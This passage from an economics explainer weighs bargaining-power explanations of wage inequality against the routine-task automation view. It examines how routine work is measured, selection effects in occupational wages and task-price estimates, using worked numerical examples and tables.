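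Unions and minimum wages are the easiest institutions to measure, but Stansbury and Summers also attribute workers' loss of power to shareholder pressure to cut labour costs and to companies contracting out work that their own employees used to do. If a bank moves its cleaners to an outside contractor, the cleaners may do the same work in the same building but no longer share in the bank's profits.

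Stansbury and Summers estimated the total loss by adding up the extra pay that workers received, compared with similar workers elsewhere, for belonging to a union, working for a large firm or working in a high-paying industry. This extra pay fell from 12 per cent of the net value added by non-financial companies in the early 1980s to 6 per cent in the 2010s. The share of private-sector workers in unions fell from about a third in the 1950s to 6 per cent by 2019. The extra pay for working in a large firm and the differences in pay between industries each fell by about a third.

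Profits support their interpretation. Most industries where workers' rents fell substantially also became substantially more profitable, as in the example where the machinist's outside option gets worse. If competition had eliminated the rents, firms would not have gained them either. The estimate depends on how much of the extra pay was rent, since large firms may also hire people who are more able in ways that surveys don't record. Stansbury and Summers point out that workers who switch jobs gain and lose similar amounts, which suggests that ability doesn't fully explain the extra pay.

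In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, Mishel and Bivens (2021) combined research on the separate causes to explain why the typical worker's pay lagged behind productivity from 1979 to 2017. They argue that changes in policy and business practice reduced workers' "exit and voice" options. Exit, the ability to leave for a better job, corresponds roughly to the outside option in the formula. Voice, the ability to demand more without leaving, corresponds to the share.

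An accounting of this kind is useful because the causes reinforce one another, but this also makes their effects hard to add up. High unemployment weakens unions, so adding the results of a study of unemployment to those of a study of unions may count the same lost pay twice. The gap between typical pay and productivity measures how the middle fared relative to the whole economy. It would exist even if wages at the bottom had fallen just as far behind, so it can't by itself explain polarisation. Stansbury and Summers's estimate has a similar limit. They found that rents fell more for workers without a college education, a group that includes both machinists and cleaners.

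### A U-shaped pattern without automation

Different parts of the wage scale depend on different institutions, so changes in bargaining power alone can make pay grow most slowly in the middle. In this invented example, each of the three people does the same work before and after, and the value of that work doesn't change.

| | Value of output | Outside option | Share | Wage | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
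| Kitchen porter | $16 | $8 → $10 | 0.25 | $10.00 → $11.50 | +15% |
| Machinist | $30 | $18 | 0.5 → 0.25 | $24.00 → $21.00 | −12.5% |
| Manager | $60 | $50 | 0.5 → 0.7 | $55.00 → $57.00 | +3.6% |

The machinist loses the union that bargained over their pay. The manager's pay rises because that union no longer presses the firm to keep top salaries down. The porter never belonged to a union, but their pay rises because a higher minimum wage or a shortage of workers has made other jobs pay better.

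The timing of changes in American institutions roughly matches the changes in wage inequality. In the 1980s, the real minimum wage and union membership both fell, and wage inequality grew across the whole distribution. From 1988 to 2000, the real minimum wage was roughly constant while union membership among men kept falling. After that, many states raised their minimums. As unions protected middle earners less and the minimum wage stopped falling, the gap between the top and the middle continued to grow, while the gap between the middle and the bottom narrowed. Fortin and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall in this lower gap among men after 2000 to institutions.

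That fall was small, however. Men's lower gap narrowed by 2 log points between 2000 and 2017, and by 5 from 1988, while their upper gap grew by 21. The institutional view therefore mainly has to explain why the gap between the middle and the top grew, and the union estimates explain less than half of that growth.

### Low-wage workers after 2020

The labour market after the pandemic is a more recent test. As the economy reopened, employers struggled to find staff, and pay at the bottom rose unusually fast. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) calculated in *The Unexpected Compression* that this reversed about a third of the previous four decades' rise in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay. Their April 2024 version reduced the figure to about a quarter, which is still a large change for such a short period.

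A shortage of workers would raise wages even in a perfectly competitive market, but the economists also found evidence that employers had lost power. Young workers without a college education became more likely to leave an employer because it paid badly, and the wage gains were concentrated among people who changed jobs. In the bargaining formula, these workers' outside option improved, so they could earn more without learning new skills or doing less routine work.

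There are other possible explanations. *Unexpected Compression*, Markus' Academy's notes on a talk by Autor, suggests that office workers may have received part of their increase as flexible hours and working from home. If so, inequality in total rewards fell less than inequality in wages. Long COVID may also have reduced the number of people available for work.

The gains outlasted the reopening. The newsletter Good Economics reports that Dube's data in *The Wage Compression that Persisted* show the compression continuing through late 2025. The latest year, however, showed signs of weakness at the bottom, where pay depends most on a tight labour market.

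This episode supports the claim that low-paid workers' wages depend on their alternatives as well as their tasks. It is weaker evidence against the task view than it may seem, because Autor had already attributed the rise in pay at the bottom during the 1990s to a tight labour market. It also does little to explain why pay in the middle fell behind pay at the top.

### Objections to the institutional view

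If lost bargaining power were the main cause of inequality, inequality should have grown much less where institutions changed less. The figures for women fit this prediction poorly. Their unionisation rate fell by 6 percentage points from 1979 to 2017, compared with 21 for men, yet their upper gap grew by 30 log points, almost as much as men's 31. Shareholder pressure and outsourcing may have affected both sexes, but economists have much less evidence on how these changed the wage distribution. Pay also became more unequal in countries with different labour laws, as Green and Sand found in Canada, although the Canadian pattern fits the task view poorly too.

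The institutional view also has difficulty explaining why so many middle-wage jobs disappeared. If a machinist still produces $30 of output an hour but now costs the firm $21 instead of $24, the firm has more reason to hire machinists. Stansbury and Summers use this argument to explain why American unemployment could fall so low without setting off inflation. But the argument also implies that employment should have grown in the occupations that lost the most bargaining power, whereas machine operators' share of American jobs fell by more than half between 1980 and 2005. Weaker unions can explain lower pay in the middle, but something else, such as automation or trade, has to explain the lost jobs.

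Another objection is that bargaining power did decline, but because of technology. Suppose a machine could do the machinist's work for $22 an hour. The firm will now pay the machinist no more than $22, so the surplus shrinks from $12 to $4, and splitting it evenly gives a wage of $20. The machinist loses $4 an hour even if the firm never buys the machine. A researcher who looked only at installed machines would find no automation at this firm and might conclude that bargaining power alone explained the lower wage.

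Stansbury and Summers accept that technology played some part in the decline of unions, but doubt that it was the main cause. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, the unionisation rate fell by almost the same proportion in industries with very different exposure to technology and trade. It also fell much more in the United States than in many other countries with access to the same machines. Farber and colleagues add that in existing models where technology drives union decline, the union pay advantage should shrink as membership falls. In their data, it stayed between 10 and 20 log points for about eight decades. But Stansbury and Summers's estimate for private-sector workers fell from 21 log points in 1982 to 15 in 2019, so this argument is weaker than the other two.

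Institutions can also affect which jobs firms automate. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, a higher minimum wage makes more low-paid jobs worth automating. A strong union could have the same effect on middle-wage jobs. If the machinist's union insists on $24 an hour, the firm saves money by buying the machine, which costs $22 an hour, but if the union collapses and the wage falls to $21, the machinist keeps the job.

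## Does the index measure routine work?

The task view needs an index that identifies work machines can do, rather than work that declined for other reasons. If a machinist's pay falls because a union collapses, the occupation still has a high routine task intensity, and an economist who looks only at scores and wages might blame automation. The examiners' ratings behind the standard index measure only indirectly whether machines can do the work.

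### Rules and repetition

Economists have used "routine" in two senses from the start. In Autor and colleagues' 2003 paper, routine tasks follow explicit rules and involve methodically repeating a fixed procedure. Haslberger (2023), in *Rethinking the measurement of occupational task content*, argues that the two variables in the standard routine score capture neither sense properly. One is finger dexterity, which musicians and craft workers need for work that is often neither repetitive nor easy to program. The other, "set limits, tolerances or standards", seems to suit junior office jobs and factory work in particular. Haslberger suspects that the researchers had certain occupations in mind and chose variables to fit them.

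The researchers checked which occupations scored high on each variable before choosing it. That is fine in itself, because a proxy doesn't have to resemble the thing it stands for. If most jobs that needed quick fingers in the 1970s also followed fixed rules, dexterity would rank occupations well enough, despite misclassifying a few, such as violinists. But if the researchers chose the variables because they picked out clerks and assemblers, the loss of clerical and assembly jobs is a less demanding test of the theory than it looks.

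Definitions of routine work can also be circular. As Haslberger notes, if a task counts as routine because machines are replacing it, then technical change affects routine tasks by definition. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on living and working conditions, avoids this in *Drivers of recent job polarisation and upgrading in Europe* (2014) by defining routine work as the repetition of unchanging procedures. Researchers can then use data to test whether machines replace such work.

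The trouble with this solution is that a task can be repetitive without being easy to program, and the reverse.

| | Repetitive | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| A program can follow the rules | Adding up columns of figures | Calculating tax for many different kinds of business |
| The work needs sight, adjustment or judgement | Making hotel beds | Restoring old buildings |

Sebastian and Biagi point out that workers can usually say how repetitive their job is, but not whether a computer could do it. One way around this, which they credit to Matthes and colleagues, is to measure the opposite of routine by asking how often people learn new things, solve difficult problems or deal with unexpected situations.

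### An index built from workers' answers

Haslberger's alternative index uses the European Working Conditions Survey, which asks people what they do at work. It combines five items from the 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015 rounds: repetitive hand or arm movements, repetitive tasks lasting under a minute, repetitive tasks lasting under ten minutes, monotonous tasks, and having to meet precise quality standards. Haslberger standardised each item, averaged the five for each worker, and then averaged across the workers in each occupation:

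routine score = (1/N) · Σ over workers of [(1/5) · Σ over items of z]

Here z is a worker's standardised answer to one item and N is the number of workers surveyed in the occupation. A packer with standardised answers of 1.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 would score 3.0 / 5 = 0.6. If the only other packer in the survey scored 0.2, the occupation's score would be 0.4. The real data cover 107,488 workers from 27 countries in 26 broad occupations.

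The new index and the standard one agree only loosely. In a comparison of 15 western European countries, the adjusted R² was 0.35, so either index accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Their rankings of occupations agree better, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.78, partly because ranking limits the influence of extreme scores. Office clerks have the most extreme score on the standard index, and their position depends heavily on which measure is used.

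| Measure | Where office clerks come |
|---|---|
| Standard index, from the 1977 DOT | The most routine occupation |
| Haslberger's survey index | Just below the median |
| Eurofound's survey index | Near the middle |
| An O*NET index that Goos, Manning and Salomons used in 2010 | Towards the bottom |

The last row comes from Eurofound, which rebuilt the O*NET index to compare it with its own. The O*NET index relied on ratings of physical demands and quality control, so it missed a good deal of filing and data entry. It also gave professionals surprisingly high routine scores, because many of them inspect or monitor things.

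Haslberger finds it implausible that clerks' work is vastly more routine than that of weavers or assemblers. That seems right for present-day offices, but the two indices differ in several ways. The examiners described clerical work before most offices had computers, while the European clerks described what was left after computers had taken over much of the typing and filing. The standard index also measures how far routine tasks outweigh other tasks, so a desk job gets a higher score for involving little physical coordination, whereas the survey index measures only how much routine work there is. An R² of 0.35 shows that researchers can't swap one index for the other, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to finger dexterity.

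The survey index also partly overlaps with the old variables, since its item on precise quality standards resembles "set limits, tolerances or standards". Haslberger defends the item by distinguishing workers who have to meet standards, and so follow rules, from managers who enforce the standards. Eurofound leaves out quality control, arguing that it may accompany routine work but isn't part of what makes work routine.

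Measures of cognitive work agree much more closely than measures of routine work. Eurofound's cognitive index and the corresponding O*NET index have an R² of 0.78, even though they use very different numbers of variables, while the two routine indices have an R² of 0.49. The routine score is the least reliable part of the task data, which is a problem for a theory that relies mainly on it.

### Is routine work in the middle of the pay scale?

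The task view can explain slow wage growth in the middle only if routine work is more common there than at the bottom. Eurofound tested this by ranking European jobs, defined as occupations within sectors, by pay. Its routine index uses repetitive movements, short repetitive tasks, monotony and a lack of unforeseen problems. Routine scores tended to fall as pay rose, with a correlation of −0.65, although they were slightly higher in the middle fifth of jobs than in the fifth below.

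Fernández Macías and Hurley (2017), in *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*, likewise found no concentration of routine work at middle skill levels. Their routine measure also did not explain the employment polarisation that occurred in parts of Europe between 1995 and 2007. Routine scores were nearly the inverse of cognitive scores, and both were associated with the growth of higher-paid occupations. They concluded that technology was not the main cause of polarisation where it occurred.

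If routine work is concentrated in the lowest-paid jobs, the task view no longer explains the squeeze on middle wages. Machines that replace routine work would harm the lowest paid most, and wage growth would rise steadily from the bottom of the pay scale to the top, as the older model with two kinds of labour predicted.

Haslberger thinks they go too far. Their index ranks all three groups of elementary occupations, which include cleaners and labourers, among the five most routine. Haslberger's ranks only the labourers in manufacturing, construction, mining and transport there, and gives higher scores to craft and machine work, which tends to pay middling wages. But even on Haslberger's index, routine work becomes more common fairly steadily down the official occupational hierarchy, with no peak in the middle. Autor and Dorn found that routine work in America peaked near the 30th percentile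 of the pay scale. The disagreement is therefore narrower than "middle or bottom" suggests, and is mostly about whether low-paid jobs such as cleaning and catering count as routine.

Whether the index measures routine work can depend on how "routine" is defined, as an American survey shows. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) analysed 1,333 workers' descriptions of their own jobs. Their routine scale combines time spent on short, repetitive tasks with a lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or trainees.

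| Occupation group | Repetitive tasks almost all the time (%) | Little face-to-face contact except with colleagues (%) | Routine scale (standard deviations from the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 4.6 | 4.3 | −0.65 |
| Professionals | 11.4 | 10.2 | −0.41 |
| Clerical | 43.2 | 29.3 | +0.57 |
| Production | 50.8 | 22.4 | +0.52 |
| Transport | 65.1 | 17.5 | +0.58 |
| Service | 53.4 | 8.1 | +0.21 |

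Service workers report more repetition than clerical workers, but clerical work scores as much more routine on the full scale because of the questions about customer contact. Sebastian and Biagi object that a lack of customer contact is often a feature of mid-level jobs and isn't necessarily connected with routine. Anyone who includes it is liable to find routine work in mid-level jobs because of how they defined it. One could reasonably defend the contact questions on the grounds that dealing with the public is hard to program, but then the scale measures several obstacles to automation, and repetition is only part of what it measures.

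Whether employment appears to have polarised also depends on how researchers rank jobs. Eurofound reports that EU employment polarised between 1995 and 2007 only if jobs are ranked by pay. If they are ranked by workers' education, or by a broader measure of job quality, the same changes look like a general shift towards better jobs. This is because many of the factory and construction jobs that were disappearing paid more than their workers' education would suggest, so they were in the middle of the pay ranking but near the bottom of the education ranking.

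Eurofound attributes the relatively good pay in these jobs partly to unions and employment regulation. If that is right, bargaining power helps explain why the lost jobs were in the middle of the pay scale, even if machines eliminated them. A full explanation would then need both the task view and the institutional view.

In *The link between routine tasks and job polarization*, Walo (2023) shows that differences in how studies measure routine work can account for their disagreement over whether routine intensity explains employment polarisation. Walo finds conceptual weaknesses in all the measures, though some seem more valid than others, and tentatively concludes that routine intensity may explain polarisation to a limited extent. *Job polarisation capturing the effects of work organisation* attributes conflicting results in European research largely to differences in how economists and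 institutional researchers characterise and rank jobs.

### Different work under the same job title

Expert scores treat everyone in an occupation as doing the same tasks. Haslberger reports that 76 per cent of the variation in routine work is between workers within occupations and 24 per cent is between occupations, but these percentages compare standard deviations. In terms of variance, which Hunt and Nunn used to measure wage inequality within occupations, the same analysis implies that occupation accounts for only about 9 per cent of the differences in routine work and about 26 per cent of the differences in complex work.

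The method partly explains the low figure for routine work. Haslberger's 26 occupations are very broad, and the calculation pools data from many countries and 15 years. People may also disagree about what counts as a monotonous task, which would appear in the data as a difference in their work. Autor and Handel used 241 detailed American occupations and found that occupation accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in their routine scale. With fewer than six workers per occupation, some of that fit is due to chance, and the usual statistical correction lowers the figure to about 36 per cent. On either figure, two people with the same detailed job title often do quite different amounts of routine work.

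One way to check whether these differences are real is to see whether they predict pay. The next table gives the wage difference, in log points, that Autor and Handel found for workers who scored one standard deviation higher on each scale.

| Scale | All workers, no controls | Workers in the same occupation | Same occupation, education, experience and demographic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | +20 | +7 | +7 |
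| Routine | −10 | −3 | −1 |
| Manual | −19 | −15 | −11 |

Abstract and manual tasks still predict pay after all the controls, so workers' answers are not just noise. Some unmeasured quality, such as confidence, could affect both what people earn and how they describe their work, though Autor and Handel doubt that this explains the results. The routine scale's association with pay is no longer statistically significant once they compare people in the same occupation, or even people with similar education and backgrounds in different occupations.

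The task view predicts that pay for routine tasks falls as machines improve, not that it is low in any given year, so the weak result doesn't refute it. The figures also aren't task prices, because people choose jobs that suit their abilities. Suppose strength makes workers more productive in every occupation, but matters most in those that reward analysis least. Workers who do more physical work could then earn less on average, even though every employer pays extra for strength. The same problem affects estimates for routine tasks.

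German data give an idea of how far expert scores can mislead in a study of pay. Among more than 27,000 workers surveyed in 2012 and 2018, those in occupations that experts rated 10 percentage points higher for abstract tasks, relative to manual ones, earned about 4.6 log points more. With workers' own reports added to the calculation, the part attached to the occupation fell to 3.2 log points. Most of the rest arose because people in more abstract occupations also tended to do more abstract work themselves:

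1. A 10-point rise in the experts' rating went with a rise of about 3.6 points in what workers said they did.
2. Each extra point of a worker's own abstract work went with 0.37 log points more pay.
3. Multiplying the two gives 1.3 log points, or 28 per cent of the original estimate.

Other versions of the calculation put this share between 26 and 34 per cent. The expert ratings described the average worker fairly well, and they predicted pay about as well overall. But an economist who used only these ratings would be assuming that everyone in an occupation does the average worker's job, and would therefore overstate what the occupation's common tasks contribute to pay and understate the importance of how workers divide the tasks among themselves.

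### Scores frozen in 1977

The standard index also does not capture changes in the work within occupations. Haslberger compared Europeans' survey answers in 2000 and 2015 and found no consistent trend in routine work within occupations. For most of the 26 occupations, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Complexity rose in almost all of them, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Employment moved away from the more routine occupations over the same period, but changes within occupations offset this, so routine work overall fluctuated without a clear trend. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* describes a similar pattern.

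By contrast, American examiners' ratings in the DOT indicate that changes within occupations reduced routine cognitive work and slightly increased routine manual work between 1980 and 1998. The two findings cover different places and decades, but they may also reflect the difference between following rules and repeating tasks. If software does a clerk's calculations and leaves the data entry, the clerk follows fewer rules of arithmetic and makes more repetitive movements, so a fall in measured rule-following and a rise in measured repetition would both be accurate.

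Updating the scores would not always improve a study. If a researcher scored secretaries in 2015, after computers had taken over their typing, the job would look much less routine, and automation would seem to have spared a non-routine job. The 1977 scores avoid this problem for the 1980s, but they fit each later decade less well and describe clerks' current work poorly.

Germany has surveyed workers about their tasks since 1979, but *Changes in workplace tasks in Germany* points out that the questions are not readily comparable between survey years, and suggests that findings on technological change are sensitive to the choice of variables. Researchers may therefore have to choose between old scores that stay fixed and newer survey scores that change partly because the questions changed.

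### The same job in different countries

Haslberger also ranked occupations separately in each of the 15 western European countries. The complexity rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of countries, but the average for routine work was only 0.78. Rankings based on all the countries together came closer to each country's own, at 0.87. If a country has too few survey answers for its own index, a pooled European index is therefore usually a better substitute than one from another single country. That counts against the common practice of applying American scores to Europe.

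Some of the disagreement between countries is probably sampling error. In a survey round of 1,000 people, each of the 26 occupations has about 38 people on average, and the smaller ones have far fewer. To reduce this problem, Eurofound looked at four jobs that employ many people in all 23 countries it studied. The table shows the standard deviation of each job's position across countries, on a scale from 0 to 100.

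| Job | Position on the pay scale | Position on the routine scale |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 13.2 | 4.2 |
| Drivers in land transport | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Construction trades | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| Retail salespeople | 10.5 | 8.1 |

In all four jobs, pay varied more across countries than routine work did, though the difference was small for retail. Teaching involves about the same amount of routine work everywhere, but teachers rank considerably higher on the pay scale in some countries than in others. This fits the institutional view, but differences in the supply of qualified teachers could also explain it. The comparison suggests that using American task scores to study European jobs introduces less error than assuming those jobs have the same pay rank in every country.

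### The case for the standard index

The best argument for the standard index is that it has predicted the effects expected of automation. American commuting zones with higher scores tended to adopt more computers and lose more clerical jobs, and European occupations with higher scores tended to shrink. A score unrelated to automation would be unlikely to predict these changes on two continents with different labour market rules.

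A measure of repetition alone would have done worse than the standard index in some important cases. In Autor and Handel's survey, transport workers report the most repetition, and service workers report more than clerks do. Yet bus and truck drivers are near the very bottom of the standard index, and American service employment grew while clerical employment declined. Computers of the 1980s could keep accounts but could not drive a bus or clean a hotel room, however repetitive workers found those jobs. For that period, the standard index was therefore right about drivers and cleaners for the reason the theory gives.

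Some evidence from worker surveys fits the theory. Bisello's *Job polarization in Britain from a task-based perspective* used British workers' reports of their own tasks and found that occupations that were more routine-intensive in 1997 tended to lose employment share by 2006.

However, prediction alone can't establish what the index measures. The index may also pick up offshoring, and many high-scoring factory jobs were in unionised industries that faced foreign competition. Fernández Macías and Hurley's negative result is also hard to interpret. It is evidence against the task view if repetition is a good measure of routine work, but otherwise they tested a different hypothesis. To choose between these readings, researchers would need to rate how easily a program could follow each task's rules, using only what was known at the time and without looking at which jobs later disappeared. The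 DOT's examiners were not asked to do this, and few workers would be able to.

### Which wage findings depend on the measure

Suppose the price of routine tasks falls by 20 log points and other task prices stay the same. If a worker keeps the same mix of tasks, their pay falls by roughly 20 log points times the share of their earnings that comes from routine tasks. The shares below are invented, but they follow the two ways of classifying jobs.

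| Job | Routine share, if routine means rule-following | Change in pay (log points) | Routine share, if routine means repetitive | Change in pay (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0.1 | −2 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Clerk | 0.6 | −12 | 0.4 | −8 |
| Machine operator | 0.5 | −10 | 0.6 | −12 |
| Manager | 0.1 | −2 | 0.1 | −2 |

The first set of shares predicts wage polarisation, with wages in the middle falling behind those at both ends. With the second set, cleaners lose about as much as clerks and machine operators, and only managers pull ahead. The two sets therefore give much the same prediction for the upper half of the pay scale but very different predictions for the lower half.

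Wage findings divide along similar lines. The growing pay advantage of managers and professionals over clerks and machine operators depends little on the measure, because researchers agree about which work is complex. Haslberger's complexity index and Fernández Macías and Hurley's cognitive index share only one question, yet the adjusted R² between them is 0.945. The slower growth of machine operators' pay in routine-intensive American areas also fits either definition, because their work scores high for repetition too.

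The choice of measure matters most for service pay. Autor and Dorn explain its faster rise in routine-intensive areas by assuming that computers could not do service work. If low-paid service work is itself routine, automation no longer explains why cleaners' pay gained on that of machine operators. A minimum wage or a shortage of workers would then be a more likely cause.

Clerical wages rose in those same areas, which is a problem for the task view if clerks do the most routine work of all. The problem is smaller if clerical work had become only about as routine as the average job by the end of the period, as the European surveys suggest.

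## Do average wages by occupation show what routine work is worth?

Suppose three clerks in an office earn $10, $20 and $30 an hour, an average of $20. They differ only in speed, so the $30 clerk posts three times as many invoices as the $10 clerk. New software then lowers the task price by 10 per cent, and the $10 clerk leaves. The other two now earn $18 and $27, an average of $22.50. The office's average clerical wage has risen by 12.5 per cent, even though both remaining clerks have taken a pay cut.

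Economists call this selection, meaning that a change in who works in an occupation changes its average wage. The lower price reduced the average by 10.5 log points and the departure of the slowest clerk raised it by 22.3, so a survey would record a rise of 11.8 log points. Selection can also exaggerate a fall. If the $30 clerk had left instead, the other two would earn $9 and $18, and the average would have dropped by 32.5 per cent, more than three times the fall in the price.

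This problem could affect Autor and Dorn's wage results, because most of the people in each occupation group in 2005 had not been in that group in 1980.

### Selection or demand?

Clerical pay rose by an extra 2.4 log points in the more routine areas, where clerical jobs were disappearing. Clerks' work may have become more valuable, but very slight selection in which clerks left could also produce a rise of that size. If a tenth of clerks leave, and they earn 25 per cent less than the average clerk, average pay among the rest goes up by about 2.7 log points without anyone getting a raise.

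The best way to tell these explanations apart is to track the pay of clerks who stay. If demand for their work has risen, their pay should rise faster than that of similar people in other jobs. If selection explains the whole increase, their pay shouldn't rise faster, and the clerks who left should mostly have come from the bottom of the clerical pay scale. If employers also offer new recruits more than they used to offer people with the same schooling and test scores, they probably value the work more.

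Even then, someone would have to check which tasks the clerks were doing. A secretary who starts training new staff may get a raise for the training while the price of typing continues to fall, and data on pay and job titles can't separate the two effects.

### Following the same workers

Cortes (2012), in *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968. The version published in 2016 covers 1977 to 2005. Cortes assumes that each worker has a separate, fixed level of ability in each kind of work, so a person can be an excellent clerk and a mediocre manager. After allowing for experience, the study attributes any remaining change in a person's pay within the same kind of work to the task price. In the office example, this means comparing $18 with $20 and $27 with $30. Both show the correct fall of 10 per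 cent.

Cortes found that the wage premium in routine jobs fell significantly. In the 2016 version of the paper, the price of abstract tasks rose by about 30 per cent relative to routine tasks, and the price of manual tasks rose by about 15 per cent. The task view predicts these changes, and they are better evidence for it than any occupational average.

The study also found strong evidence of selection. More able routine workers tended to move up into abstract jobs, while less able workers tended to move into manual jobs. Routine occupations were therefore losing workers from both ends of the ability range, which could raise or lower their average wage. If the $10 and $30 clerks both leave, the one who remains earns $18, and the average falls by exactly as much as the price.

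Workers who moved from routine to manual jobs took a significant pay cut at first. But over longer periods, people who left routine jobs had faster wage growth than those who stayed. People with good prospects elsewhere are more likely to leave, so those who stayed might not have done better by leaving.

The price estimates similarly assume that workers do not change jobs because their abilities have changed or because they have discovered new abilities. If clerks who get better at clerical work tend to stay and those who don't tend to leave, the stayers' pay rises partly because they have improved, and the estimates understate the fall in the price of routine work.

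### Where routine workers went

In the task models, displaced clerks and machine operators without degrees usually move into manual work. Scotese (2022), in *Task reallocation*, checked this with the 1979 cohort of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, whose members were aged 14 to 22 when the survey began. The study covers their jobs from 1982 to 2018 and uses 162 O*NET ratings to distinguish 24 kinds of task instead of the usual three. An occupation counts as intensive in a task if it scores in the top tenth for that task. Scotese treats mathematics as routine, arguing that it is easy to turn into code, whereas the standard index counts it as abstract.

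Many people who left a routine job took another one. When people without four years of college moved into non-routine work, 45 to 64 per cent of the moves were into abstract tasks, depending on the kind of routine work they had left. Only 17 to 23 per cent were into physical tasks, and 13 to 22 per cent were into mostly low-skilled jobs that were not intensive in any of the 24 tasks.

The label "abstract" fits some of these jobs only loosely, though. Dealing with angry or aggressive people counts as an abstract task, so the category includes parking attendants, waiters and security guards. The wage results give a better idea of who gained. They compare a worker's pay with their own average during the same period, after allowing for the other tasks in the job.

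| Kind of work entered by people without four years of college | 1982–93 (log points) | 1994–2004 (log points) | 2006–18 (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design | +10.6 | +22.6 | +33.0 |
| Managing staff, money and materials | +7.4 | +10.3 | +19.4 |
| Dealing with conflict | −14.3 | −18.4 | −15.4 |
| General physical work | −9.0 | −18.3 | −28.3 |
| Not intensive in any task | −5.3 | −11.2 | −11.9 |

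Of these workers' moves, 37 to 38 per cent were into the three kinds of work with wage losses, and 22 to 31 per cent were into abstract tasks with wage gains. Among graduates, only 7 to 14 per cent of moves were into those three kinds of work.

The growing penalty for physical work does not fit easily with the task view. If manual task prices were catching up with routine ones, as Cortes estimated, the wage loss from moving from a routine job to a manual one should have shrunk over time, but in Scotese's data it tripled. Age may be one reason. By 2006 everyone in the cohort was over 40, and a machinist who has to start again at 50 loses more accumulated skill than one who does so at 25. The last period also had far fewer observations than the first, 1,697 compared with 11,156. Scotese's figures are therefore better evidence of what workers lose when they move than of how task prices changed.

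### Estimating task prices from test scores

Böhm (2020), in *The price of polarization*, compared men from two generations at the same age to avoid the effects of ageing. The sample has 3,054 men who were 27 between 1984 and 1992, and 1,207 who were 27 between 2007 and 2009. They come from the 1979 youth cohort and its successor, which began in 1997. Both surveys include tests of mathematical, verbal and mechanical ability that most members took before starting their careers.

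The method first uses these scores, along with a few other characteristics, to predict how likely each man is to do abstract, routine or manual work. It then compares the pay of men with the same scores in the two generations. Approximately,

change in average pay = p_A · Δπ_A + p_R · Δπ_R + p_M · Δπ_M

where p is the probability of doing each kind of work, averaged over the two generations, and Δπ is the change in its task price in log points. For example, suppose one type of man has a 60 per cent chance of doing abstract work and a 30 per cent chance of doing routine work, and another type has chances of 20 and 70 per cent. Both have a 10 per cent chance of doing manual work. If the abstract price rises by 25 log points relative to the routine price, pay for the first type grows by 10 log points more. A clerk who becomes a cleaner still has the same test scores and stays in the same comparison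 group, so moves between occupations don't distort the result.

| Change in task price between the generations | Estimate (log points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, relative to routine | +25 | +1 to +49 |
| Manual, relative to routine | +33 | −45 to +111 |
| Routine | −4 | −19 to +10 |

Böhm concludes that task prices polarised, but the evidence is much weaker for manual work than for abstract work. The range for the manual price runs from a large relative fall to a tripling. When Böhm allowed men to differ in how much they valued each job's working conditions, the manual estimate varied between −8 and +28 log points. The abstract estimate was steadier, at around 20 to 25 log points in most versions, but was no longer statistically significant.

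Average wages in manual occupations lagged behind the estimated price. They fell in the youth surveys and hardly rose in the larger Current Population Survey. Selection could explain this gap, since less able routine workers moving into manual jobs would pull the average down. But the price estimate is so imprecise that it's hard to know how large the gap is.

The method also assumes that men with the same test scores were equally skilled in both generations. This seems reasonable, because men's average scores and the correlations between the scores barely changed. Women's scores improved, which is one reason Böhm left women out. Another limitation is that the "tasks" are three broad groups of occupations. Transport workers are in the routine group, even though bus and truck drivers rank among the lowest occupations on the standard index of routine task intensity.

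Gottschalk, Green and Sand instead calculated how much selection could matter. Suppose an occupation loses a fifth of its workers. The median wage of those who remain would be the old 60th percentile if everyone who left came from the lower-paid half, and the old 40th percentile if they all came from the upper half. If the median fell below the old 40th percentile, pay for the work itself must have fallen too. The three economists narrowed these limits with assumptions about who moves, and found that task prices polarised until 2000 and then all fell.

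Even if task prices polarise, the wage distribution may not. Suppose a cleaner earns $10 and a clerk $12, and the manual price rises by 20 per cent while the routine price falls by 10 per cent. The cleaner now earns $12 and the clerk $10.80. The lower wage has risen by only 8 per cent and the higher wage has not changed, because the two workers have swapped places. When Böhm gave every man in the older generation the estimated price change for his job, the result matched the growing gap in the upper half of the wage distribution but left the lower half flat. Adding the rise in the real minimum wage between the two periods brought the lower half much closer to the actual change.

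### Following groups of people instead of occupations

Comparing occupations can also miss some of the damage from automation if, as in Acemoglu and Autor's 2011 model, displaced clerks push down pay in other jobs. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) and its supplement address this by comparing wage growth from 1980 to 2016 across 500 demographic groups, defined by sex, age, education, race and whether people were born in the United States.

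For each group, they calculated task displacement, an estimate of how much of its work machines had taken over:

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (routine share of the group's pay there / routine share of all pay there) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share)

An industry's labour share is the part of its value added that goes to workers. The following invented example shows why the formula combines this share with routine work.

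1. The labour share in car manufacturing falls by 20 per cent, from 60 to 48 per cent of value added. The formula treats this as a sign that machines have taken over a fifth of the industry's work, measured by pay.
2. Routine jobs account for 40 per cent of pay in the industry. If all the lost work was routine, half of the routine work has gone.
3. One group gets 60 per cent of its car-industry pay from routine jobs. Losing half of that means losing 30 per cent of its work in the industry.
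4. The group earns 40 per cent of its total pay in car manufacturing, and labour shares elsewhere have not changed. Its task displacement is 0.4 × 30, or 12 per cent.

Another group might earn the same 40 per cent of its pay in the car industry but get only 10 per cent of that from routine jobs, so its displacement would be 2 per cent.

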